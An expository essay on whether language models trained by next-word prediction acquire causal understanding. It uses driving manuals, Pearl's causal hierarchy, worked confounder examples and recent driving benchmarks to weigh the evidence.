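# Next-word prediction and causal understanding: what a language model trained on driving manuals can and cannot know

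## What next-word prediction learns and what a causal model contains

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a neural network trained to continue text. Training adjusts the network in small steps, using a very large body of writing, until it can predict well what comes next. A causal model describes which variables determine which others, and how. Anyone who has one can work out what would happen if something changed, for instance if every driver slowed by ten kilometres an hour or a motorway lost its lighting. Researchers in AI, statistics and philosophy disagree about how far training on text can supply that ability. The question matters in practice because companies now use language models to take actions, and people choose actions for their effects.

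Suppose a language model has read every driving manual ever printed. It can recite the stopping distance at any speed, the order of priority at an unmarked junction and the fine for parking on a tram line, in the wording of any country. The case for letting it drive is that the manuals contain what a driver has to know, and the model has memorised them. The case against is that the model has learned only which sentences follow which, while a driver has to deal with actual wet roads. On this view the model is a content-to-content map, a function from a piece of text to likely further text, and the text need not refer to anything. The cognitive scientist Elan Barenholtz comes close to this view in *LLMs show language does not describe reality*, where he argues that language models produce coherent continuations without grounding them in external reality. He thinks human language works the same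 way, so he does not regard this as a defect peculiar to machines.

The example resembles work that researchers have already done. *Can LVLMs Obtain a Driver's License?* collected more than a million items from driving handbooks, theory tests and simulated road tests in various countries for models that handle both pictures and text. *Passing the Driving Knowledge Test* (2025) drew exam questions for such models from the driving manuals of U.S. states. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler had general-purpose language models drive a real Toyota Corolla on a course of cones, which Tangermann (2026) reported in *Scientists Download Frontier AI Model Into Self-Driving Car Let It Loose*.

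Prakash and Friston (2026), in *The Infinity of the Brain and the Void of the Machine*, ask readers whether they would trust a large language model to drive their children to school. They clearly expect the answer to be no, partly because they think such systems have no world model. Whether this is true depends on what a next-word predictor learns and what counts as a world model, and their essay is imprecise about both.

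### Predicting the next token

In both training and use, a language model estimates how likely each possible token is to come next in a text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are mostly whole words but can also be pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each token belongs to a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and some current models have more than 200,000, according to the philosopher Wolfgang Pietsch (2026) in *Words as Difference Makers*. The network takes the tokens so far as input and returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary, with the probabilities adding up to 1. To write, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until it draws a token that marks the end. Pietsch remarks that the most human-like text comes from occasionally choosing a less probable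 token.

In training the text already exists. The software hides the next token, the network assigns its probabilities, and the software then compares them with the token that really came next. Nobody has to label anything by hand, which is why the training text can run to many billions of words. A loss function measures how far off the prediction was, and language models typically use the cross-entropy loss:

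L = −Σ p(i) log q(i)

The sum runs over every token i in the vocabulary, where q(i) is the probability the network gave to token i and p(i) is the token's probability under the true distribution. For a single training instance, p(i) is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all the others. Every other term is zero, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next.

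Suppose the network is given "When the light is red, you must" and assigns a probability of 0.7 to "stop", 0.2 to "wait" and 0.1 to everything else. If the manual continues with "stop", the loss is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. If it continues with "wait", the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. An optimisation procedure called gradient descent then adjusts each of the network's parameters (GPT-3 had 175 billion) in the direction that reduces the loss. If the manual continued with "stop", one adjustment might raise that word's probability to 0.72 and lower the loss to 0.33.

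Many such nudges lower the network's average loss. Suppose that across all the manuals this line continues with "stop" nine times in ten and with "wait" once in ten. A network that gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2 has an average loss of 0.48. A network that gives "stop" 0.99 and "wait" 0.01 does hardly better, at 0.47, because its loss is 4.61 whenever the next word is "wait". The average is lowest, at 0.33, when the network gives exactly 0.9 and 0.1. In general, the average cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies of the continuations, given the text so far. Training therefore pushes the network towards P(next token | text so far).

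That quantity describes texts. Pietsch therefore suggests reading a language model as a huge collection of probabilistic laws, each of which leads from a sequence of tokens to a distribution over the next one and depends far more on its context than a law of physics does. The loss doesn't refer to roads, rain or brakes, but the people who wrote the manuals knew about them and filled the pages with causal claims, such as that worn tyres lengthen the stopping distance and that wipers help you see. A network that predicts such sentences well will reproduce the claims.

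The formula leaves open whether the network learns anything more than the sentences. Most long passages occur only once, so the network can't copy their frequencies and has to generalise from similar passages. It might rely on surface likeness, or on something that works like knowledge of what the passage is about. The loss is lower for whichever predicts better. Pietsch thinks that training recovers causal structure, and that this structure matches the world where the training texts are well chosen, while a defender of the content-to-content view thinks it recovers the habits of writers.

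All this concerns only pre-training, the first stage in making a current assistant. Engineers then usually fine-tune the network on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces whole answers or series of actions, a grader or an automatic check scores them, and further training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Reinforcement learning thus trains the model to score well rather than to match existing text. Cosmos-Reason2, the best-performing model in *CausalDriveBench* (2026), a test of causal reasoning about traffic, went through these stages. Its developers started from a pretrained model for images and text and added fine-tuning and reinforcement learning aimed at the physical world.

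Current models also use tools by writing commands that other software carries out and receiving the results as further input. The models in the trial by Ramabadran and colleagues drove this way, one command at a time. So even a proof that next-word prediction cannot teach some fact about causes would apply only to pre-training. A further argument would be needed to extend the proof to a system that has also acted and received scores for its actions.

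### Three kinds of causal question

Much of the vocabulary for talking about causes comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pietsch counts Pearl's framework as one of the two dominant ones in modern causal inference. The other, which goes back to the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin, compares what happens to someone under a treatment with what would have happened without it. Pearl sorts questions into three kinds.

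A question of association is about what you can infer from one observation about another. For example, how likely is a car to crash on this trip, given that you see its wipers running? This probability is written P(crash | wipers on), and anyone with enough records of ordinary trips can estimate it by counting.

A question of intervention is about what happens when somebody sets a variable from outside. For example, if a law required every car to run its wipers on every trip, what share of trips would end in a crash? Pearl writes this share as P(crash | do(wipers on)). The "do" means that the wipers are on because of the law rather than whatever usually leads drivers to switch them on.

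A counterfactual question is about what would have happened in a particular case if part of it had been different. For example, suppose a car crashed in the rain with its wipers off. Would it have crashed if they had been on?

Association and intervention sound similar in ordinary speech, and the numbers for the two are often the same. The numbers can differ when there is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things occur together even if neither causes the other. Rain is a confounder of wiper use and crashes because it leads drivers to turn on their wipers and also makes the road slippery.

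To calculate with such a case one needs a structural causal model. It has three ingredients: the variables; for each variable an equation that gives its value from the values of its direct causes; and a probability distribution over the background factors that the model leaves unexplained. An intervention then has an exact meaning. Delete the equation for the variable in question, put the chosen value in its place, and leave every other equation alone. For the wipers, with invented figures, the model comes to this:

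- **Rain** falls on 20% of trips.
- **Wipers** are on in 95% of rainy trips and 5% of dry ones.
- **Crash** risk is 0.004 in rain with wipers, 0.02 in rain without them, and 0.001 in dry weather whatever the wipers are doing.

### The wiper calculation

Over 100,000 ordinary trips these figures produce the following counts.

| Kind of trip | Trips | Crash risk | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, wipers on | 19,000 | 0.004 | 76 |
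| Rain, wipers off | 1,000 | 0.02 | 20 |
| Dry, wipers on | 4,000 | 0.001 | 4 |
| Dry, wipers off | 76,000 | 0.001 | 76 |

Of the 23,000 trips with the wipers on, 80 ended in a crash, a risk of about 0.0035. Of the 77,000 trips with the wipers off, 96 ended in a crash, a risk of about 0.0012. Someone who saw only these totals would find that cars crash nearly three times as often with the wipers on, and might advise drivers to leave them off.

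If the wipers are forced on in every trip, there are still 20,000 rainy trips, because wipers do not affect the weather. At a risk of 0.004, these give 80 crashes. The 80,000 dry trips, at a risk of 0.001, give another 80, for a total of 160 crashes and an overall risk of 0.0016. If the wipers are forced off instead, the rainy trips give 400 crashes and the dry ones 80, an overall risk of 0.0048. Wipers cut the risk to a third, but the association points the other way, which is a worse error than exaggerating the effect.

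Written out, with the sums running over rain and dry weather, the two calculations are:

P(crash | wipers) = Σ P(crash | wipers, weather) × P(weather | wipers)

P(crash | do(wipers)) = Σ P(crash | wipers, weather) × P(weather)

The two calculations use the same crash risks and differ only in how they weight rainy and dry trips. About 83% of trips with the wipers on are rainy, compared with 1.3% of trips with them off. Counting ordinary trips therefore compares wet roads with dry ones and attributes the difference to the wipers. Under the intervention, 20% of trips are rainy whether the wipers are on or off, so the comparison is fair.

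Someone who also has weather records can therefore predict the effect of the intervention without running an experiment, provided they know that rain is the confounder. The table does not contain that knowledge. Someone who believed that wipers cause rain would count the extra rain as an effect of the wipers, and would correctly derive from that false belief and the same four rows that wipers nearly triple the risk. The belief is absurd only because everyone already knows that rain leads drivers to use their wipers. Elias Bareinboim and colleagues have proved that associations do not in general determine the answers to questions about interventions.

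Real systems have made the observer's mistake. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a neural network trained to tell malignant from benign skin lesions in photographs. It tended to classify a lesion as malignant when the picture included a ruler, because rulers appeared more often with malignant lesions in the training pictures, presumably because doctors measure the lesions that worry them. This shortcut worked on pictures from the same source, but it would be unreliable if someone had laid a ruler beside every lesion.

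A language model trained only on accident records might well learn the misleading association between wipers and accidents. If it were also trained on driving manuals, it would have encountered the advice to use wipers in rain and could repeat it when asked. The advice is right, but repeating it is weak evidence of causal understanding, which is the ability to answer or act correctly when the causes at work change, including in ways not seen before.

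A better test changes the mechanism. Suppose a new windscreen coating sheds water so well that a driver in the rain sees just as well without wipers. Only one number in the structural model changes: the crash risk in rain with the wipers off falls from 0.02 to 0.004. Forcing the wipers off now gives an overall risk of 0.0016, the same as forcing them on, so the wipers no longer affect the risk. On ordinary trips, though, cars with running wipers would still crash more than three times as often as other cars. The manuals, printed before the coating, would still recommend wipers, and a reader would have to know the purpose of that advice to see that it no longer applies.

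Answering the counterfactual question also requires an account of how individual crashes happen. Suppose 20 of 1,000 rainy trips without wipers end in a crash, and only 4 of the same 1,000 would have if the wipers had been on. The counterfactual question is how many of the 20 crashes wipers would have prevented. If wipers never cause a crash, the 4 are among the 20, and wipers would have prevented the other 16, or 80%. But the moving blades might distract a few drivers who would otherwise have got home safely, so the 4 could be entirely different trips. In that case, wipers would have prevented all 20 crashes. The crash risk with wipers on is the same in both cases, as is the risk with them off, so an experiment that assigned wipers to trips at random and recorded only the crashes could not distinguish the two.

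Without such an account, one can give only a range, here 80% to 100%. Alexander Balke and Pearl published methods for computing such ranges in 1994. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) cites their work and asks how models that predict traffic could answer the question.

### World models and their grades

People who credit language models with causal knowledge often say these models have a world model. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts that the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943, before AI was a field, that an organism with a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head could try out alternatives and pick the best before acting. The article contrasts this with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of separate rules of thumb that each work in some situations but don't form a consistent whole and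 may contradict one another. A driver with enough of these rules might still drive well for years.

The meaning of "world model" has become unclear. *World Models* (2026), a survey that draws on 322 sources, calls it an umbrella term for systems that must do very different things, including driving simulators and neural weather forecasters. Of the several definitions Mitchell collects from the literature, the loosest requires only internal representations that simulate aspects of the external world, while others require those representations to preserve causal structure, at least as far as the agent's tasks require.

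In reinforcement learning, "world model" has a stricter, more formal meaning. It is a model that takes the agent's current state and an action and predicts the next state, or a probability for each possible next state. This is the useful sense for a driver because it includes the driver's actions. For example, the model could predict where the car will be in one second, given the road, the car's speed and the pressure on the brake. The term "world model" without qualification is best kept for this sense.

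Representations weaker than a causal model can still be useful. In a recorded talk, *Language Models as World Models*, Jacob Andreas of MIT asks whether networks that generate text build representations of the world that the text describes. In a blog post that Mitchell summarises, he ranks possible representations by the questions each could answer. Mitchell's examples come from the solar system, and each has a counterpart in driving.

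A look-up table stores fixed answers to fixed questions. It can return the speed limit outside a school only if it contains that exact question. A map shows static relations among things. A reader can use a map of the solar system to find which planet is closest to the Sun, or a road map to find which of two towns is nearer the motorway, even if nobody has asked about those two towns before. But a map does not show where Mercury and Earth will be at noon tomorrow.

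An orrery, a mechanical model whose planets move as they do in the sky, can predict where the planets will be. A forecast of the usual Monday traffic can similarly predict a queue at half past eight. Both fail when the question departs from the usual course of things. An orrery cannot show how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun had five percent more mass, because its gears reproduce the planets' motions without representing gravity, and the Monday forecast is no help on the morning a bridge closes. A simulator represents the underlying forces, so it can compute the effects of changing the Sun's mass or closing the bridge. This lets it answer certain counterfactual questions as well as make forecasts.

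The important division among these grades, in terms of Pearl's three kinds of question, is between the orrery and the simulator. An excellent orrery may forecast better than a crude simulator as long as nobody interferes. Accuracy on ordinary days therefore does not show whether a model is an orrery or a simulator, just as a perfect record of ordinary trips did not show what wipers do.

*CausalDrive* (2026) distinguishes two families of models that generate video of traffic. One family receives the complete future paths of all road users and draws the scene. Such a model cannot show how a cyclist would react if the car braked, because the cyclist's reaction was part of the input. The other family receives past frames and the car's own action and has to generate what comes next, which makes it a world model in the strict sense. However, these predictors often ignore the action, a fault that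 *CausalDrive* calls "posterior collapse". They then show much the same plausible road whether the driver brakes or accelerates, so they cannot show how the action would change the scene. Even a predictor that does respond to the action may have learned only an association between braking and hazards, since in recorded drives people brake when there is something to brake for.

Maps and orreries are tools, and Mitchell notes that somebody has to read them. Andreas accordingly ranks models by how much work the user must do to get an answer, as well as by which answers they can provide. In a trained network, it is unclear what plays the part of the user. The network could also hold an accurate internal map of a junction and still predict the next token without using it.

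One network can also deserve different grades in different situations. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) defines a "local world model" as one that operates in only some of the situations the network meets. Its motivating example is a language model that researchers tuned on descriptions of actions in one narrow domain. They found evidence that the model tracked the state of that domain, but there was no evidence that the same representations affected how it handled text on other subjects. The paper speculates that local world models may be the most anyone can hope to find in general-purpose systems. A model trained on driving manuals could then have something like a simulator for stopping distances, which the manuals explain with formulas and worked examples, but at most a look-up table for what to do when a tram and an ambulance reach a junction together.

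## How language models do on the driving test and at the wheel

A learner driver in the United Kingdom has to pass a theory test in two parts. The first has 50 multiple-choice questions on topics such as signs, safety and vehicle handling, and the pass mark is 43, or 86%. In the second part, which tests hazard perception, the learner watches 14 one-minute clips filmed from the position of a driver or motorcyclist and clicks when a hazard starts to develop. A hazard is something that will force the driver to change speed or direction. The learner scores up to five points for each one, depending on how promptly they click. Car drivers need 44 points out of 75 to pass.

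Pei, Wu and colleagues, in *Methodology and Benchmark for Automated Driving Theory Test of Large Language Models*, tested language models on a version of both parts of the driving theory test. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, passed the written part and failed hazard perception. This is roughly what someone who regards a language model as a content-to-content map would have predicted. But the two parts also differ in ways that have little to do with causes.

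### Rules in words and in pictures

For the written part, Pei and colleagues collected 726 practice questions, of which 109 came with a picture. One text question asks what to do at the end of a road when parked vehicles block the view (stop, then edge forward). Nine of the twelve models that took the text questions scored above 86% on them. Pictures lowered the scores of all three models in this table:

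| Model | 617 text questions | 109 picture questions | Average of the two | All 726 counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.6% | 79.8% | 88.2% | 94.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.4% | 77.1% | 85.2% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.0% | 77.5% | 84.8% |

The official score is the average of the percentages for text and picture questions, so each picture question counts nearly six times as much as a text question. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell just short under this scoring, but would have passed comfortably if every question had counted equally. The paper's introduction lists Claude as having passed, while the abstract and conclusion report that only GPT-4o did.

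High marks on such questions are weak evidence of anything beyond memorization. The practice questions came from a public website, so the training data of a model trained on the web may have included them along with the answers. GPT-4o also scored 98% and 96% on two official 50-question papers, but these are at least as easy to find.

American questions give a better idea of which rules cause trouble. *Passing the Driving Knowledge Test* used GPT-4o to write 26,000 text questions from 51 official handbooks, and people then checked them. GPT-4o itself scored 92% when it could reason step by step and look up handbook passages. Even with that help, it scored only 77% on speed and distance limits, numbers that the imagined reader of every manual could recite. Its overall score fell to 79% when the wrong options were more tempting.

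Smaller models had more difficulty with right of way. Llama 3.1, a Meta model with eight billion parameters, answered 48% of the text questions about intersections correctly. After training on the questions, and with the same aids as GPT-4o, it reached 92%. GPT-4o answered 97% correctly. GPT-4o scored only between 51% and 60%, depending on the junction and the camera angle, when the right-of-way questions used pictures from a driving simulator that showed cars of different colours waiting at a junction. Guessing would give 25%. It recognised traffic signs in pictures about 94% of the time.

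The rules of priority are the same in both formats, so the model probably does worse because it has trouble reading the junction's layout, or applying a rule to a layout that nobody has described in words. A driver has to do both, but neither failure shows that the model misunderstands why one car has to wait for another.

The study also tested whether learning the theory helps with driving. After training on the exam questions alone, one model, InternVL-2.5, predicted the path of a real car with an average error of 2.71 metres, down from 3.06. Another model's error fell only from 2.98 to 2.91 metres. The same training lowered InternVL-2.5's score for choosing suitable actions in street scenes from 0.55 to 0.41, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on examples of that task raised the score to 0.71, and adding the exam questions to those examples raised it to 0.73. Learning the theory seems to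 help a model slightly if it also trains on the task itself, but its benefit without that training is doubtful.

### Hazards and moving scenes

For the hazard test, Pei and colleagues cut 54 official clips into still frames 0.2 seconds apart and had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini label each frame as hazardous or not, with up to 30 frames in memory. GPT-4o flagged 270 of the 272 hazardous frames, but also 1,139 of the 1,223 harmless ones, so its precision, the share of flagged frames that were hazardous, was only 19.2%. GPT-4o-mini's precision was 21.6%, although the paper's introduction gives a figure below 20% for both models. Flagging every frame would have given a precision of 18.2%, so GPT-4o hardly distinguished developing hazards from ordinary streets when judged frame by frame.

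The points score is harder to interpret because it depends on an overlap threshold that the official test doesn't have. The researchers joined neighbouring alarms into events and gave points only if an event overlapped enough with the real hazard. They measured the overlap by dividing the time the alarm and the hazard shared by the total time the two covered. Suppose a hazard lasts three seconds, and an alarm starts at the same moment but lasts seven. The overlap is 3/7, or 0.43, so the alarm scores nothing if the threshold is 0.5. A learner who clicked when the alarm started would get full marks, since a click has no length. With the threshold at 0.2, GPT-4o scored all 270 available points, though it also raised 49 false alarms alongside the 54 real hazards. At 0.5, both models scored about half the points, less than the 59% a human candidate needs.

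GPT-4o flagged a scene in which a pedestrian in a green jacket was on the pavement near the kerb. Its report included a warning that the pedestrian might cross and advice to slow down. This what-if reasoning is sound. *CausalDriveBench* defines an object as "active" if the car would behave differently without it, "dormant" if a single movement within half a second could make it active, and a "distractor" if it has no bearing on the car. The pedestrian was at most dormant, and only active objects should prompt a response in the hazard test. Pei and colleagues suggest that the excessive caution came from a lack of driving-specific training, from fine-tuning that penalised underestimating risks, and from the wording of the prompt. On that account, the models could foresee the danger but were poor at judging how likely it was.

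Vision and timing probably contributed too. Still pictures had lowered GPT-4o's score by 17 percentage points in the written part. Thirty frames cover only six seconds, and a slow build-up may start earlier. GPT-4o also answered about 2.2 written questions a second, while the clips supplied five frames a second, so it might not have kept up with live traffic even if it had judged every frame correctly. The study did not test human candidates on the same frames, a comparison that would have helped to separate these explanations.

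The same pattern of full detection and many false alarms appears in *Vision and Language* (2026), a hazard-screening study that used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture fits a phrase. One set-up checked clips against phrases for seven specific kinds of hazard and the general phrase "hazard". It raised an alarm in every dangerous clip, but also in 66% of the harmless ones. Requiring both the general phrase and at least one specific phrase to match reduced false alarms to 30% of harmless clips. Newer tests focus more on foresight. *BD-HazardVLM* (2026) tests whether models can separate latent from immediate risks on roads in Bangladesh. *Predicting Risks Before They Happen* (2025) collects 523 scenes in which an early sign, such as another driver's reaction to something out of view, appears a median of 1.63 seconds before the danger is visible.

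*Probing Multimodal LLMs as World Models for Driving*, an older study by Sreeram, Wang and colleagues (2024), shows how a model's expectations can override the images it is given. The researchers gave models three, six or nine frames from a car's camera, taken half a second apart, and asked simple questions about motion. Some clips came from a Lexus in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and others from the team's simulator, DriveSim. GPT-4o was right 56% of the time about whether the car was going forwards or backwards and 48% of the time about whether it was speeding up or slowing down. Guessing would give 50% on either question. GPT-4o did better on questions about other traffic, scoring 77% on spotting congestion. No model was right even half the time when choosing among three paths around obstacles.

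GPT-4V, the predecessor of GPT-4o, answered "forward" for every clip. When a barrier was placed in front of a reversing car to make the motion obvious, the model described the barrier as getting smaller and more distant but concluded that the car was moving forward. Cars on roads nearly always move forward, so the answer follows a strong association even though it contradicts the model's own description. These results are for 2024 models and do not indicate how current ones would do, but they show that a model can describe the relevant evidence correctly without basing its answer on it.

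### Copying a driver and the brake-light case

Training on recordings of people driving is a natural way to supply what the manuals lack. At each moment, the system predicts the driver's next action from what the camera showed. This method, called behavioural cloning, is the simplest form of imitation learning. It resembles next-word prediction, with a driver's actions in place of a writer's words. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) analyses one way it can fail, using the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes.

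Suppose, with invented figures, that a recording has 3,000 frames and the driver brakes ten times, for 30 frames each. A dashboard light comes on one frame after the driver presses the brake pedal and goes off one frame after the driver releases it. A network whose input includes the dashboard may learn to brake whenever the light is on. This rule is wrong on the first frame of each braking, when the driver has reacted to a pedestrian but the light is still off, and on the first frame after the driver releases the pedal, when the light is still on. That makes 20 mistakes in 3,000 frames, or 99.3% accuracy. Learning to recognise pedestrians is much harder and might give a lower score. The light rule would do just as well on recordings kept back from training, because a human was driving in those too.

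When the network drives, the brake light is off at first, so the network doesn't brake and the light stays off. It doesn't brake even when a pedestrian steps out. The rule's ten mistakes at the start of braking were the ten times the driver decided to brake, but a high average score hid them.

In Pearl's notation, P(brake | light on) is 0.97 in this recording, because the driver is braking in 29 of every 30 frames with the light on. P(brake | do(light on)) is only 0.10, the ordinary share of braking frames, because a mechanic switching on the light would not make the driver brake. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the hazard on the road as the confounder, because it makes the driver brake, which turns on the light. Covering the dashboard solves the problem, and the network drives better despite having less information.

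De Haan and colleagues deliberately produced the effect in simple control tasks and video games by adding the previous action to the network's input. In the games, the action appeared as a small symbol on the screen. In Pong, the network with the symbol predicted unseen demonstrations more accurately than the network without it, but played worse. De Haan and colleagues also cite driving results by Wang and colleagues from a realistic video game, where networks that received the car's past positions predicted recorded driving better than networks that didn't, but drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

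Their remedy is to use interventions to find out which inputs cause the driver's actions. They first train one network that can work from any subset of its inputs, where each subset is a guess about those causes. Then they either let different versions act and favour the guesses that earn high scores, or ask the expert what to do in the situations where the versions disagree most. More recordings of the same kind would not necessarily help, since the light would predict braking in those too.

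The problem was still open in late 2026. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls it a "standing hazard" of imitation learning and describes cases similar to the brake-light one. A network that knows the car's speed may learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and one that sees its own history may repeat its last action. According to the paper, each case has needed either its own fix or burdensome questioning of an expert during driving, and nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another. It also notes an earlier paper that denied any causal confusion and attributed the problem to distribution shift, in which the system's own actions lead it into situations unlike the recorded ones. The two diagnoses are compatible in the brake-light case. The shift does harm because the network relies on something that changes when the network starts driving.

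A language model trained on driving manuals can state that braking turns on the brake light and not the other way round. In 2026, several groups tested whether such statements affect its driving.

### Stated reasons and chosen paths

The general-purpose models that Ramabadran and colleagues put in a Corolla drove by issuing commands. Engineers also build models specifically for driving, called vision-language-action models. These take in camera images and the car's recent motion, often write a few sentences of reasoning, and output a path for the next few seconds. A model might write that a pedestrian is entering the crossing and then plan to slow down. It might have produced the same plan without the written reasoning, even though the reasoning looks like an explanation.

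In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested this by rewriting the model's reasoning, keeping the images the same, and having the model plan the path again. One edit changed a nudge to the left around a truck into a nudge to the right. Because any change of wording can shift the path slightly, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase that kept the meaning. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

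Alpamayo-1.5, a model from Nvidia, responded most to the changed content. Its path moved by 0.64 metres on average, about 19% of the 3.28 metres it moved when the cameras went blank. In two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the reasoning or replacing it with meaningless filler had a much larger effect than changing its meaning. For ORION, a rewritten decision had no more effect than a paraphrase. A small effect is sometimes reasonable, because a good driver should disregard an instruction to move right if the cameras show a truck there. A path that depends on whether there is text but hardly on its meaning is harder to excuse.

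The researchers also compared unedited reasoning with the path that went with it. When AutoVLA's reasoning gave a direction, left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes. For Alpamayo-1.5 this happened in 71 of 155, no better than chance. The test may be a little unfair to Alpamayo, because a nudge to the left on a road that bends right can still end on the right. AutoVLA's reasoning and path usually agree even though the reasoning has little influence on the path. The likely explanation is a confounder, since the same images and route instructions produce both, so agreement alone does not show that the reasoning affects the path.

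Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, tried to train a model to connect its reasoning more closely to the path it plans. They distinguish reasoning that improves performance from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model reached its decision. They trained a second model to check whether each step of the reasoning fitted the scene, the previous step and the path, and used the results as a reward. On German roads, 61% of outputs passed every check, against 43% for a planner rewarded only for accurate paths, but the average path error grew from 4.17 to 4.32 metres. As they acknowledge, consistency is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't prove it, since a model could still work out the path in some other way and write reasoning to match.

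They then had an image generator paint hazards such as fires, oncoming cars and falling cyclists into 66 street scenes. The planner trained for consistency responded appropriately in both its reasoning and its path in 7.6% of the scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. The reported 1.6-fold improvement amounts to about five scenes against three. In one scene with a cyclist, the planner trained only for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down but sped up. The percentages are rough because none of the models had trained on generated images and another AI model judged the responses, but they are still very low for hazards designed to demand a reaction.

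*CausalDriveBench* tests 13 models on both knowledge and driving. The models answer questions such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red, and they plan paths for changed scenes. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Across the models, accuracy on the questions was essentially unrelated to accuracy in predicting the car's actual path (a correlation of −0.1, where 1 or −1 would be a perfect relation). With only 13 models, the test could have missed a moderate relation, but a strong one is unlikely.

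Training a model to drive can also make it worse at causal questions. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 34 percentage points below Cosmos-Reason2, the model it was built from. In another such pair, the driving model scored only two points lower. *CausalDriveBench* attributes the difference between these losses to the rewards used in reinforcement learning. Losses were largest where the reward tied the model's reasoning to recorded paths, and smallest where it graded answers to questions separately from the driving. Part of Alpamayo's loss may come from badly formatted answers, because the test marks any answer it can't parse as wrong and Alpamayo scored below chance.

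### What driving systems add to text

Driverless cars already operate commercially on public roads, and text plays a small part in how they learn. The traditional design has separate components for perceiving the surroundings, predicting what other road users will do and planning a path. Newer systems learn the whole task at once from large amounts of recorded driving. They take in images from several cameras and sometimes readings from lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

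Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a research system of this newer kind in *LMGenDrive*. Its designers first train a vision network to detect objects, read traffic lights and predict the car's path. The network turns each moment's camera images into about 2,000 tokens, which another component condenses to eight. A language model receives these eight tokens and a navigation instruction in plain language, then outputs a series of points for the car to pass through. Conventional control software converts the points into steering, throttle and braking. During training, the language model also guides a video generator that produces the next stretch of camera footage. This gives the system practice at predicting how a scene develops, which the manuals can describe only in general terms.

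The designers test the system in a closed loop, where each action changes what the car meets next. Most of the path tests described above were open-loop. They compared a planned path with a recorded one, or with another plan, without having the car follow it. A network that brakes only when the brake light is on could do very well in an open-loop test but would fail a closed-loop test at the first emergency. Shao and colleagues report that *LMGenDrive* clearly outperforms earlier systems in closed-loop tests. However, they switch off the video generator during driving to save time. The system therefore doesn't use generated futures to choose its actions, and anything it has learned about consequences has to be in the network that chooses the path.

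## The case that predicting text leaves causes out

Several researchers think a system trained to predict text will lack knowledge of causes, however well it predicts. They see this as a more basic problem than misjudging hazards or misreading junctions, which better vision or more practice might reduce. Their reasons are quite different, so answering one may not answer the others.

### Choosing what to look at

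A brain learns about the world only through signals from the eyes, ears and skin. The neuroscientist Karl Friston argues that people perceive by forming a hypothesis about what is causing these signals, predicting what they would sense if it were right, and revising it when the prediction fails. They also influence which signals they get, because what they see depends on where they look. Friston calls this view of perception and action active inference.

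A driver at a junction where parked vans block the view can check a mirror, look left or edge forward. To choose, the driver needs some idea of what might be behind the vans and how the view will change as the car moves. The choice therefore requires a model of what causes the driver's sensations, including the driver's own movements.

In StarTalk's *The Simulation Within with Karl Friston*, a recorded conversation, Friston contrasts language models with a two-year-old who learns to recognise a beach ball anywhere by moving around it and seeing it in different settings. Language models get all their data without having to choose any of it, so he concludes that they don't have to build the kind of model that choosing would require. He grants that they select in one sense, since a mechanism called attention picks out which earlier words to use in predicting the next, but it picks from text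 that somebody else has supplied.

In *Generating meaning* (2024), Pezzulo, Parr, Friston and colleagues add that a living thing has to predict and control what it will sense as a result of its own actions. Each action therefore tests its model. A learner who presses the brake too hard finds out at once what that does, whereas someone reading accident records finds out only what tends to go with hard braking.

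The weakest step in Friston's argument is the inference that a language model does not build a causal model because it need not build one. Having to choose data is one reason to acquire a causal model. If predicting text well is another, a language model could acquire one without choosing any data.

Language models are also less passive than Friston suggests. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) point out in *Predictive Minds* that a model's output changes the world when people carry out a plan it wrote, or when other software uses its text. They argued that the models of 2023 lacked a fast loop from acting to perceiving the results, because developers trained a new generation only about once a year and little information about a model's effects reached its training data. They expected commercial pressure to close the loop.

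Developers have since partly closed this gap. An assistant that searches the web writes its own query, reads the results and decides whether to search again, so it chooses some of its data. An assistant that writes a program can run it, read the error message and change a line. Changing the line is an intervention in Pearl's sense, though on a very small part of the world.

In *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*, Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025) consider this reply and call such steps pseudo-actions, partly because a single network produces both words and actions, while in their theory of the brain one function predicts and another chooses actions. Separating these functions may help a system apply what it has learned to new tasks, but a command has the same effect on a computer whichever part of the network issued it. Their avocado example is more persuasive. A language model can write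 that an avocado is soft, but it has never felt one give when pressed. It has also never felt a brake pedal go soft, which a driver may have about a second to recognise.

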